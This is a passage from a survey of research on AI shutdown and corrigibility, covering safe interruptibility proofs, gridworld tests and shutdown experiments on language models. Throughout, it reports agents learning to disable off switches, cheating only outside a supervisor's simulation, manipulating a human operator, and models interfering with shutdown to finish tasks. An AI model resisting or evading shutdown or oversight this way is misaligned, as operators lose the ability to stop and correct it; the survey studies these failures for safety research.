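This is less than 40 once $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already knew that a confident robot would bypass a fallible human, so the calculation is not new. Neth used it to separate learning from deferring. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice if it can book the hotel anyway, but it expects to do worse if it is bound by her answer.

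Whether Rob defers therefore depends on its prior, and Neth thought that a correct prior over human preferences would presumably be as hard to write down as a correct reward function. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers that task. He also thought that proving AI systems will defer requires strong assumptions about how they reason, which may not fit real systems. Weaker assumptions would fit more systems but prove very little. He left open whether some intermediate assumptions could fit real systems and still support a proof, and noted that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these formal models.

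## Safe interruptibility: an answer for learning agents

The robot in the off-switch game reasons about what a person wants, but most learning agents of the time just tried actions and came to favour those that had earned the most reward. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written "Corrigibility", asked whether such an agent would learn to avoid its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which they presented that June at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, defined what it would mean for an agent not to learn this and proved that Q-learning, a common method, already meets the definition.

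MIRI announced the paper as a new approach to corrigibility and explained how it differed from utility indifference. Utility indifference was meant for cases where programmers change an agent's final goals, while safe interruptibility covers cases where they intervene to change its behavior without changing its goal.

The two papers also make opposite assumptions about the goal. Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button because the normal goal $U_N$ might be wrong. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, and they worry that people who stop the agent during training may distort what it learns about the task.

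### A robot that stays indoors

In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, a more important job, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time. When it rains while the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down quickly and bring it indoors, and the robot earns nothing. Carrying is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

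The designers had ranked the two jobs correctly, and the person with the button was only protecting the robot. But nothing in the robot's experience shows that the shutdowns come from outside the task, so to the robot they look like a drawback of carrying boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that the obvious remedy, deleting every interrupted episode from the robot's records, is likely to introduce its own bias. For instance, if people stop a robot only when it is about to drop something, deletion leaves records in which it never drops anything.

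"Safely Interruptible Agents" changes the robot's behaviour and leaves its records alone. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, with another one, such as stopping at once or stepping back from a cliff. The robot's records then show that it stopped, as if by its own choice, and that stopping earned nothing, instead of showing that carrying a box sometimes earns nothing.

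An interruption scheme has three parts. A function $I(h)$ determines whether to interrupt the agent after the history $h$, perhaps because an operator has sent a signal. The interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ determines what the agent does then. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that an interruption called for at time $t$ takes effect. If the agent's own policy is $\pi$, the probability that it actually takes action $a$ is

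$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid h) \;+\; \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by comparing what an agent's own policy would earn with what the best possible policy would earn. They make this comparison in the situations the agent reaches while people keep interrupting it, but assume no further interruptions for either policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{INT}$, there is a sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which the gap shrinks to zero over time. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

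A safely interruptible agent therefore learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Because people do interrupt it, it does not, in general, collect as much reward as it could. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent that maximizes its reward under interruption is not safely interruptible.

The proof uses a small example in which each step of delay halves a reward's value. The agent can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 a step, worth 1.8 in total, or also use a second place and get 1 a step, worth 2. Operators interrupt it in the second place at least half the time, and an interrupted step there gets no reward, which lowers the second option's value to less than 1.75. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will stay where nobody interrupts it, so the operators never get to use their button.

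### Q-learning, Sarsa and the next action

Q-learning and a related method called Sarsa both keep a table with an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After every step, the agent moves the entry for the action it has just taken towards a target. The target is the reward $r$ plus an estimate of what the new situation $s'$ is worth, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

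$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning values the new situation by the best action available there. It is therefore an off-policy method, which learns the value of the best behaviour whatever the agent actually does. Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action the agent takes next, so it is an on-policy method and learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour.

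Suppose the warehouse robot has gone outside and learned that carrying a box there is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values being outside at 1, the value of the best action there, no matter how often somebody makes the robot stop. That is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot keeps going outside.

Sarsa's target is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which averages 0.5, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, in general, Sarsa learns the value of its policy with the interruptions included and does not meet even the weaker definition.

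Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with one change. When someone interrupts the agent, the repaired version calculates the target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced. On a wet day the robot stops, but the algorithm calculates the target as though the robot had gone on to carry the box. They call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible.

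All these proofs assume a world with finitely many situations, where the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action in every situation infinitely often. No mistake can be permanent in such a world, so the proofs don't cover the irreversible mistakes that a safety device should help prevent.

The results also depend on treating the interruption as a change to the agent's action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments from DeepMind, includes a version of the problem in which an interruption holds the agent in place whatever it tries to do. In the warehouse, the robot would try to carry the box and a person would lift the robot off the ground. The robot would then record that carrying earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Even with Q-learning, it would value carrying at 0.5 and prefer to sort boxes. To get the guarantee, a designer has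 to build the button so that it overrides the robot's choice of action, and the algorithm has to be given the action the robot actually took.

A method's safety depends on whether its learning rule includes modified actions when estimating the future, not on whether it is off-policy or on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, which covers any difference between the action an agent selects and the action it carries out, including interruptions, safety constraints and broken motors. Q-learning ignores all such differences in the long run. So does a version of Sarsa that samples the next action from the agent's own policy, even though it is on-policy.

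Langlois and Everitt also answered part of a question Orseau and Armstrong had left open about methods that search directly for a good policy. Some of these methods try out whole policies and keep the ones that actually received the highest total reward. The totals include every loss from interruption, so the search favours policies that avoid interruption, even if nobody intends it to. In a simulated test, one such method learned to disable an off switch.

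Langlois and Everitt point out a drawback of ignoring interruptions. An agent that ignores anything that changes its actions also ignores damage to itself that would change them. A robot that learns to disregard its off switch in this way may also disregard the risk of breaking its own arm.

### A button that works only some of the time

An agent that people always stop in the same situation cannot learn what reward it would have received there. If it rained every day and every shutdown took effect, for example, the robot would never carry a box and could not learn that carrying is rewarded. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let an interruption take effect only with probability $\theta_t$, which starts below 1 and approaches 1 as training goes on. This means the agent sometimes carries on after a press and learns from the result.

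One schedule that they prove sufficient sets the probability that a press takes effect at $1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has been in the situation and $c$ is a positive constant no greater than 1. If $c$ is 1, a press takes effect 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% of the time after 10,000. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable from the start but leaves the agent fewer chances to learn.

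Orseau and Armstrong stress that $\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent stops once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it. An operator who presses it early in training, when the agent is least predictable, therefore has the least assurance that it will work. Orseau and Armstrong asked whether $\theta_t$ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

### In what sense ignorance is indifference

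In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues cited a proof that ignoring shutdown is in a certain sense equivalent to being indifferent to it. The proof is in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two agents that are betting on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails. The other has no such belief, but receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it has bet. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the first because it thinks heads is impossible and the second because its bet doesn't affect its reward if the coin lands heads.

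Their theorem generalises this to any event $Z$ whose probability the agent cannot influence. An agent with reward $R$ that acts as if $Z$ were impossible behaves exactly like an agent with accurate beliefs whose reward is a constant $c$ if $Z$ happens and $R$ otherwise.

Suppose an agent has a 0.3 probability of being shut down whatever it does, and that if it stays on, plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 8. An agent that ignores shutdown compares 10 with 8. An agent that receives a constant reward $c$ for shutdown compares $0.3c + 7$ with $0.3c + 5.6$. Both agents choose A for any value of $c$.

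The condition on $Z$ is severe. If plan B also prevents the shutdown, the agent that ignores shutdown still chooses A, but the other agent compares $0.3c + 7$ with 8 and chooses B if $c$ is less than about 3.3. Soares and colleagues had proved this failure for a fixed shutdown reward. Operators usually press a button because of something the agent has done, so in practice the agent can nearly always influence the probability of a press.

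Armstrong and O'Rourke show another connection that does not need this condition. They rewrite the repair to Sarsa as a bonus, which the agent receives whenever an interruption replaces the action $a$ that it would have taken with a different action $a'$:

$$\alpha\gamma\,\bigl[\,Q(s',a) - Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves an entry in the table. For the warehouse robot on a wet day, the bracket is 1 − 0 = 1, which is what the robot lost by stopping. The correction that Soares and colleagues examined in 2015 has the same structure: it adds what the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts what it expects with the press. For Q-learning the bonus is always zero because its target does not depend on the next action, so Q-learning needs no repair. Safe interruptibility closely resembles utility indifference, but it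 is applied step by step to a learning rule instead of once to a utility function.

### An ideal agent as a counter-example

Agents that use Q-learning with a table are far less powerful than those that worried Soares and colleagues. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to show that safe interruptibility was not limited to simple learners. They noted that some people, citing Omohundro and Bostrom, expected a superintelligent agent to resist shutdown because shutdown would lower its expected reward. "As a counter-example", they offered a proof about an ideal agent too powerful for any computer to run.

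The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined as a planner that considers every computable environment it might be in. AIXI does not explore enough to guarantee that it eventually behaves optimally, so Orseau and Armstrong used an agent by Tor Lattimore and Hutter instead. This agent works through an infinite list of deterministic environments, in which chance plays no part. It adopts the first one that fits everything it has seen and follows the best plan for that environment. Now and then it acts at random for a while, and these spells grow longer over time. If a random spell turns up something that would not happen in the adopted environment, the agent moves down the list.

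With a slightly higher rate of exploration, this agent is safely interruptible in every computable deterministic environment. The result covers only the weaker definition, so the agent's behaviour becomes optimal on average but may lapse occasionally. The probability that a press takes effect rises very slowly, as $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. With a natural logarithm, it takes more than $10^{43}$ steps to reach 99%. Neither limitation matters much in an argument about what is possible in principle.

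More importantly, the agent's models of its environment don't represent the possibility that somebody may replace its policy halfway through a plan. It can predict a great deal about its surroundings, including, presumably, that a person is walking towards a button, but it picks the plan that would be best if it carried the plan out. Omohundro's argument is about an agent that foresees its own shutdown and takes the loss into account. Orseau and Armstrong's agent is extremely capable but never does this, so it does not contradict the argument. Their two-place example confirms the argument, since an agent that takes interruptions into account when it maximises its reward does avoid them.

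The proof does refute the looser claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent will resist being switched off. An agent can be very good at learning and planning and still be indifferent to interruption, if the designer chooses what it optimises. Langlois and Everitt support Orseau and Armstrong, pointing out that many reinforcement learning algorithms systematically fail to maximise reward when people modify the agent's actions, although people sometimes assume, as Omohundro did, that reinforcement learning always produces agents that maximise reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that agents that ignore this kind of interference "sidestep" Omohundro's argument, but only under assumptions about the agent's reward that real settings may not fully satisfy.

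In *Interruptibility*, a short 2017 article, Yudkowsky called the paper groundbreaking but thought it did not address the case of advanced AI. He argued that the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it can't help with an AI that foresees the first interruption and acts in advance. This objection is right about Q-learning and Sarsa. It is less fair to the paper's ideal agent, which plans ahead but still disregards interruptions because its planning leaves them out.

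His other objection, which applies to all three, is that an AI able to examine its own code would discover the part that makes it disregard interruptions. That part reduces the reward the AI is pursuing, so the AI would have no reason to keep it. The proofs cannot account for such a discovery because they treat the agent's learning rule as fixed and out of its reach. MIRI had been studying agents that can rewrite themselves since before the 2015 paper, and from that perspective a guarantee is weak if it lasts only while the agent does not understand itself.

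### How much of the 2015 problem it solves

The result covers only the parts of the five conditions in "Corrigibility" that concern the shutdown button, not those that concern the agent's other behavior.

| Condition from 2015 | A safely interruptible learner |
|---|---|
| An incentive to shut down on command | Has no need of one, because the interruption overrides its policy, though reliably only late in training |
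| No incentive to prevent a press | Meets this in the long run, if interruptions act on its choice of action |
| No incentive to cause a press | Meets this on the same terms |
| Subagents and successors that also obey | Not covered |
| Normal behaviour otherwise | Meets this in the long run, for a reward that the designers got right |

The learner improves on the indifferent agent of 2015 in one respect. The indifferent agent would build a mechanical arm to press its own button whenever a coin landed tails. A learner that ignores interruptions gains nothing from the arm, because it evaluates a press after tails as though it would carry on with the coin still showing tails. Soares and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy.

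The learner also has the other main fault of the 2015 agent. It does not prepare to be stopped, so it has no reason to make its construction machinery halt either. Orseau and Armstrong discussed a related problem as future work, using the example of a robot that people switch off for an hour at two every morning. The robot should not resist, but it should put its tasks in order beforehand, which a robot that ignores interruptions will not do. They thought this "may require a completely different solution".

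The definition also doesn't rule out manipulation. The learner is indifferent to whether people press the button, so it has no reason to deceive them about that, but it could still mislead them if doing so raised its reward in some other way. It also has no reason to protect or repair the button, as Soares and colleagues had wanted a corrigible agent to do. A robot that could get slightly more reward by driving over the button's cable would do so, whatever the consequences for its operators.

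The reward also has to be correct. Once the operators release the button, the agent returns to the policy that is best for its reward function. If that function is wrong, people can stop a safely interruptible agent as often as they like, but it learns nothing from their interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rightly described the result as complementary to their own. Their off-switch robot treats a press as information about what a person wants, but it needs a sound model of that person, whereas the interruptible learner works without either the model or the information.

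### When several agents learn together

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, found that the guarantee fails when there is more than one learner. Their 2017 paper, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him.

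Bob's car therefore does best by tailgating. It receives a small penalty for following too closely, but Adam never brakes as a result. Adam still has full control of his car, but when it snows and he needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe this as the cars having found a way to manipulate Adam, although neither car has any model of him and both learn only by trial and error. This is the closest this line of work came to the manipulation that Soares and colleagues feared. It can happen even when each car's learning algorithm is safely interruptible by itself.

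The 2016 definition was also hard to apply to several learners, because it refers to the best policy. The best policy for one learner depends on what the others do, and there is often no guarantee that their policies will converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the definition with a requirement on each step of learning. Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the actions they take, what they learn next must not depend on how likely interruptions are. The agents must also keep trying every action.

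Whether agents meet this requirement depends on what they can observe. Joint action learners observe what every agent does and estimate a value for each combination of actions. If Adam's car brakes, Bob's car records the result under "Adam brakes", separate from its other results. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such agents meet the requirement if each uses a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, so this kind of learning takes a lot of computation.

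Independent learners see only their own actions and treat other agents as part of the environment. Even Q-learning fails for them. In the proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. The more often this happens, the less often the first agent earns a reward by playing 0. It can't tell that interruptions are forcing its partner to play 1, so it learns that 0 is a poor choice.

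The solution is to signal to all the agents after each step whether any of them was interrupted, so that they can discard that step. This seems to be the remedy that Orseau and Armstrong had warned against. El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that it works in their model because an interruption depends on the situation and the chosen action, not on what happens afterwards, so discarding the interrupted steps leaves a fair sample of the outcomes. If people marked steps as interrupted because they had ended badly, the agents would discard the bad outcomes and learn that they do not occur.

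The paper appeared at NIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its proofs cover agents that store their learned values in tables. The EPFL group left neural networks for future work, and thought a network might learn too much from the situations that interruptions had put it in.

### The "big red button"

Orseau and Armstrong wrote in their abstract that an operator may now and then need "to press the big red button". Within weeks the phrase was in headlines. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed coverage from seven outlets, including Newsweek, BBC News, Gizmodo and Business Insider, and called it "often hyperbolic".

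ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* said that researchers had developed the button to stop any AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule over humanity, but nothing in Orseau and Armstrong's paper limits how intelligent an agent becomes. Newsweek described an "off switch" and a framework to prevent advanced machines from ignoring commands to turn off and going rogue. Business Insider was more accurate, reporting that the aim was for agents not to learn to prevent people from taking control. But Orseau and Armstrong had written that an agent should neither prevent interruptions nor seek them, and the article mentioned only agents that "seek to prevent" human control. It left out the worry that an agent might try to get its button pressed, which had taken up much of the 2015 paper.

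El Mhamdi and colleagues called the "big red button" description misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch. Yudkowsky complained of "uninformed media coverage" and wrote that the paper does not solve the general problem of an AI that tries to stop people from switching it off.

The paper's own framing was partly to blame for the journalists' misreading. Its abstract mentions the button, the danger that an agent might disable it, and the claim about ideal agents, and its introduction presents that claim as an answer to fears about superintelligence. A reader who stopped there could easily mistake a theorem about bias in learning for a device that controls rogue machines.

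The meaning of "interruptibility" has since moved towards the popular one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. Orseau and Armstrong had more or less assumed a working button and asked what the agent would learn from it.

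## Experiments with simulated agents and language models

The 2015 paper contains theorems but no experiments. Programmers could not test the kind of agent that Soares and colleagues assumed, because nobody had one. Such an agent would already have a probability for every observation and two fully specified utility functions, and it would be intelligent enough to plan around its own shutdown.

Experimenters therefore had to simplify the problem. They replaced the planner with a learner that discovers its off switch by trial and error, and they replaced the programmers' decision to use it with a random event or a fixed rule. They left out persuasion and the building of subagents. They could then test whether a learning algorithm learns to avoid interruptions after experiencing some.

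In an early experiment, Richard Möhn cited the 2015 paper and remarked that solutions to the problem were still theoretical. He used a standard exercise in which a learner balances a pole on a moving cart, in a version published by OpenAI that ends the attempt whenever the cart moves more than one unit to the right. With interruptions, the cart's average position was about 0.06 units further left under a variant of Sarsa and 0.09 further left under Q-learning, the method that should ignore interruptions in the long run. Möhn drew no firm conclusion and said he had "more questions than answers". His set-up also did not meet the conditions of the theorem, because an interruption ended the attempt instead of replacing the learner's action. The learner had no way to disable the interruptions, and Möhn listed adding one as a possible next step.

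### A button in a warehouse

Jan Leike and seven colleagues at DeepMind, including Orseau, built a test with such a button for *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The suite covers eight kinds of safety problem, and this test, the off-switch environment, covers safe interruptibility.

The agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal square. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The short route runs through a narrow corridor, where people often need to stop the agent to keep it from colliding with workers. On one square in the corridor, the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted. If it is, it has to stay there until the episode ends, still losing a point per step. It can avoid this by first taking a detour over a button that disables the interruption.

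Suppose the short route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 4. An agent on the short route earns 50 − 10 = 40 if it isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −30. On the detour it always earns 50 − 14 = 36, so an agent that maximises its reward will press the button.

DeepMind also gave each environment a second score, the performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers want. In this environment, it equals the reward in episodes without an interruption. The short route scores 40 and the detour 36, so an agent that leaves the button alone scores higher, even though it often fails to arrive. Leike and his colleagues called this score an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility. It can fail, for example, if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

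"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two algorithms that used small neural networks. A2C is on-policy, like Sarsa, and Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, is off-policy. Each algorithm trained for a million steps in 20 separate runs. The results exclude the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training was unstable. A2C learned to press the button that disabled interruptions, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions.

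Orseau and Armstrong's work had suggested this result. Their theorems cover agents that store values in a table, so Rainbow's result is some evidence that the principle also holds for neural networks. But the result depended on a small change to the code, which made Rainbow learn from the move the interruption forced on it ("up") instead of the move it had chosen ("left"). The test was also easier than the case in the theorems, where interruptions become almost certain. Here the probability stayed at 50%, so Rainbow got through the corridor on half its visits and had plenty of opportunity to learn what lay beyond it.

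### Which algorithms press the button

The DeepMind result suggested that agents trained off-policy leave the button alone and agents trained on-policy press it. Langlois and Everitt tested this on a smaller version of the environment with Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for a good policy.

They also used DeepMind's whisky-and-gold environment, in which an agent heading for a gold coin can drink whisky for a small reward. The whisky makes the agent move mostly at random, so it has trouble reaching the gold.

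| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's next action | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action carried out | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Yes | No |

The second row contradicts the simple rule. The last two columns also confirm the drawback of ignoring interruptions, since every algorithm that left the switch alone also ignored the whisky's effects and drank it. To get the right behaviour in both environments, a designer must decide case by case whether the algorithm records the action the agent chose or the one it carried out.

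Langlois and Everitt's third environment tested for something close to the deception that worried Soares and colleagues. An agent can do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in its reward function to gain an extra point. Before the agent acts in the real world, a supervisor runs its policy in a simulation and stops the agent if it cheats there. Q-learning cheated in both the simulation and the real world, and the supervisor stopped it. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in the real world, which earned it the highest reward. Langlois and Everitt compared this to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", although the algorithm has no model of the supervisor and found this behavior only because it earned more reward.

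### Credit for the problem

*AI Safety Gridworlds* credits the problem of safe interruptibility to Orseau and Armstrong. It cites "Corrigibility" and *The Off-Switch Game* for the underlying idea that an agent may have an incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. DeepMind therefore took this idea from the 2015 paper, but took the definition of safe interruptibility and the proposed solution from later work by its own researchers.

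One remedy DeepMind suggested is that people could teach an agent, through a learned reward, that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad. DeepMind hoped that the learned penalty would generalise to mechanisms the agent had not seen before, which a list of forbidden actions would not do. This remedy would probably not have satisfied Soares and colleagues, whose 2015 paper objected to penalties of this kind because they leave the underlying incentive in place.

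### A robot in a virtual world

In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Brent Harrison of the University of Kentucky proposed hiding the interruption from the robot. In their design, pressing the button disconnects the robot's software from its body and connects it to a simulation of its surroundings. A person can then stop the body or steer it to safety while the software continues the task in the simulation and keeps collecting reward.

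Reconnecting the software is harder, because the person may have moved the body away from its work. If the robot loses reward while it walks back, it can still learn that the button is bad for it. Riedl and Harrison therefore make a temporary copy of the software, which walks the body back without learning anything. The original stays in the simulation until the body reaches a place that gives the highest reward the robot has ever received.

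The experiment tested the design in a gridworld with a Q-learning robot that earns 10 points for each step at its workplace and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walks around and sometimes presses the button, which sends the robot away in a random direction. The robot can disable the button by going to it. Each trial lasts 1,000 steps.

| Situation | Total reward | Disables the button |
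|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Virtual world | 9,967 | No |
| Virtual world, without the temporary copy | 9,758 | No |

Under these rewards, disabling the button takes the robot only two extra steps away from work, so it is worth learning. In the virtual-world design, the body spent 263 steps away from the workplace, but the software lost no reward. The temporary copy also matters more than it appears to in the table. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one square and removed the penalty for walking, the robot without the copy disabled the button every time, while the full design still worked.

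The third row seems to contradict the theorem that Q-learning is safely interruptible. This is probably because a person moves the robot in that experiment, whereas the theorem applies only to interruptions that override the robot's choice of action.

Riedl and Harrison cited Orseau and Armstrong as the first to introduce the "big red button problem". They did not cite "Corrigibility" but repeated part of its analysis. They considered compensating the robot for the reward it loses during an interruption, but rejected this because the right amount is hard to calculate and too much could give the robot the wrong incentive. They also warned that if the task is easier in the simulation than in reality, the robot may learn to get itself interrupted. The second and third conditions in "Corrigibility" rule out these two failures, and Riedl and Harrison's design avoids both only as long as the simulation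 is accurate.

Riedl and Harrison's design meets the other conditions less well. The robot's body stops on command, but its software keeps running, and nothing ensures that machines the robot has built stop too. The design also relies on giving the robot a false belief, whereas Soares and colleagues ideally wanted a system that understands it may be flawed. Riedl and Harrison acknowledged that they could guarantee nothing if a robot could inspect and change its own code, which is the kind of robot the 2015 paper was written for.

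### Learning from interruptions and foreseeing them

The second row of the table shows how these robots differ from the agent that Soares and colleagues described in 2015, which would have foreseen the first press. A robot that had finished training before the first interruption never disabled the button, although people pressed it 50 times and the robot lost more than 4,000 points as a result. It had never learned that interruptions would lower its score, and it could not work this out for itself.

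A gridworld can show whether an algorithm learns to avoid interruption, but not whether a capable planner would reason that it should resist. DeepMind presented its environments as minimal checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to be safe in more complicated ones, but an algorithm that passes may still fail elsewhere.

### Language models that receive a shutdown notice

Language models made another kind of test possible because a model can read that someone is about to shut it down and reason about this in words, without ever having experienced a shutdown. The first tests were questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and others found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. The paper also cautions that choosing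 to keep running in a test does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could finish. That July, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined why models did this in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each version of the instructions, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its work.

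| What the model had read | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| The task and, later, the shutdown notice | 7% |
| Also an advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Also that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Also that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. Google DeepMind concluded that it had been unclear to the models which instruction took priority, and that the test gave little evidence of a drive to survive. In 89% of the failures that occurred despite the advance instruction, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Palisade's clarified instructions had reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Google DeepMind found them less effective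 than its own.

### Whether this is the incentive of 2015

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the model had done just what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. It had recognised that shutdown would stop it from finishing and had acted on this until a stronger instruction outweighed it. A member of the team replied that such reasoning is narrow, because it depends on the task the user has set and disappears when the user adds a rule. He was more worried about a model with a lasting goal of its own that it would protect in any context. The reader thought the distinction mattered little, since a model that rediscovers in every new task that staying on is useful will behave much the same way.

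On this point the reader is closer to the 2015 paper, whose agent resists shutdown only because it would prevent the agent from achieving its goal. A model that resists in the middle of a task and complies at the end fits this argument well. The results therefore count against an innate survival drive but not against the incentive Soares and colleagues described. They are only weak evidence for that incentive, because Gemini often treated the situation as a puzzle to solve.

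The clarified instructions worked, but they do not solve the 2015 problem either, because telling a model that shutdown outranks its task in effect gives it a different goal. The harder part was rewarding obedience without creating other bad incentives. *Corrigibility Transformation* attempts this, first with simulated learners in an adapted version of DeepMind's off-switch environment, and then with three language models prompted to pursue a version of a coding goal that should give them no reason to resist shutdown. The prompt stopped the models from trying to avoid being shut down for gaming the coding tests.

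### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, cites the 2015 paper for the shutdown problem. It inserted shutdown requests into records of software work, such as fixing bugs in real programs, and asked seven models how they would continue, collecting 63,000 responses. The six kinds of request ranged from a plain order to stop to a warning that the budget was nearly spent. A model could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from its operator.

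The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate in any single setting, at 11.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Without the signature check, the rates were much higher. On one set of tasks, Qwen's rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Some of this caution was justified, because a model that disobeys an unsigned request may be protecting its operator from an intruder. When Biyani and colleagues hid a false request in the files a model was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

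Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. In the developer conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in these conversations, the model put the task first, as the 2015 argument would predict. In nearly a fifth, it agreed to stop but chose the wrong command, the one for postponing a shutdown. Another model classified these stated reasons, and Biyani and colleagues warn that they do not establish what caused the behaviour.

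A review of the wider evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), judged self-preservation in current models "weakly plausible", based on two other studies. One of these put 16 models in acute crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. The review considered role-playing and simple instruction-following viable alternative explanations. It also noted that neither study looked for subtle resistance, such as a model hiding its abilities or preparing long in advance.

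Biyani and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their test, which begins when the model receives a request to stop. The test therefore covers the first of the 2015 paper's five conditions, shutting down when the button is pressed, but not the second, not preventing anyone from pressing it. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant.

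## Researchers who rejected the problem or its framing

Most of the researchers who thought this work misguided were responding to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or to public warnings by people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and few argued with "Corrigibility" itself. Even Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who published a long critique of off-switch research in 2018, discussed three papers that came after "Corrigibility" but did not cite it. These critics doubted that anybody needed the theorems about $U_N$ and $U_S$, but none of them disputed the theorems themselves.

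The case for needing them has four premises:

1. Advanced AI systems will act like maximisers of a fixed objective.
2. Such systems gain by avoiding shutdown.
3. Their operators could not simply override them.
4. Research on the problem is useful now, before such systems exist.

Anyone who rejects one of the four claims has a reason to ignore the shutdown problem, even if the mathematics is sound. Soares and colleagues had conceded part of the critics' case in advance, writing that AI systems as intelligent as people might not exist for some time and that programmers could easily make simpler agents stop at the press of a button.

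### Intelligence without goals

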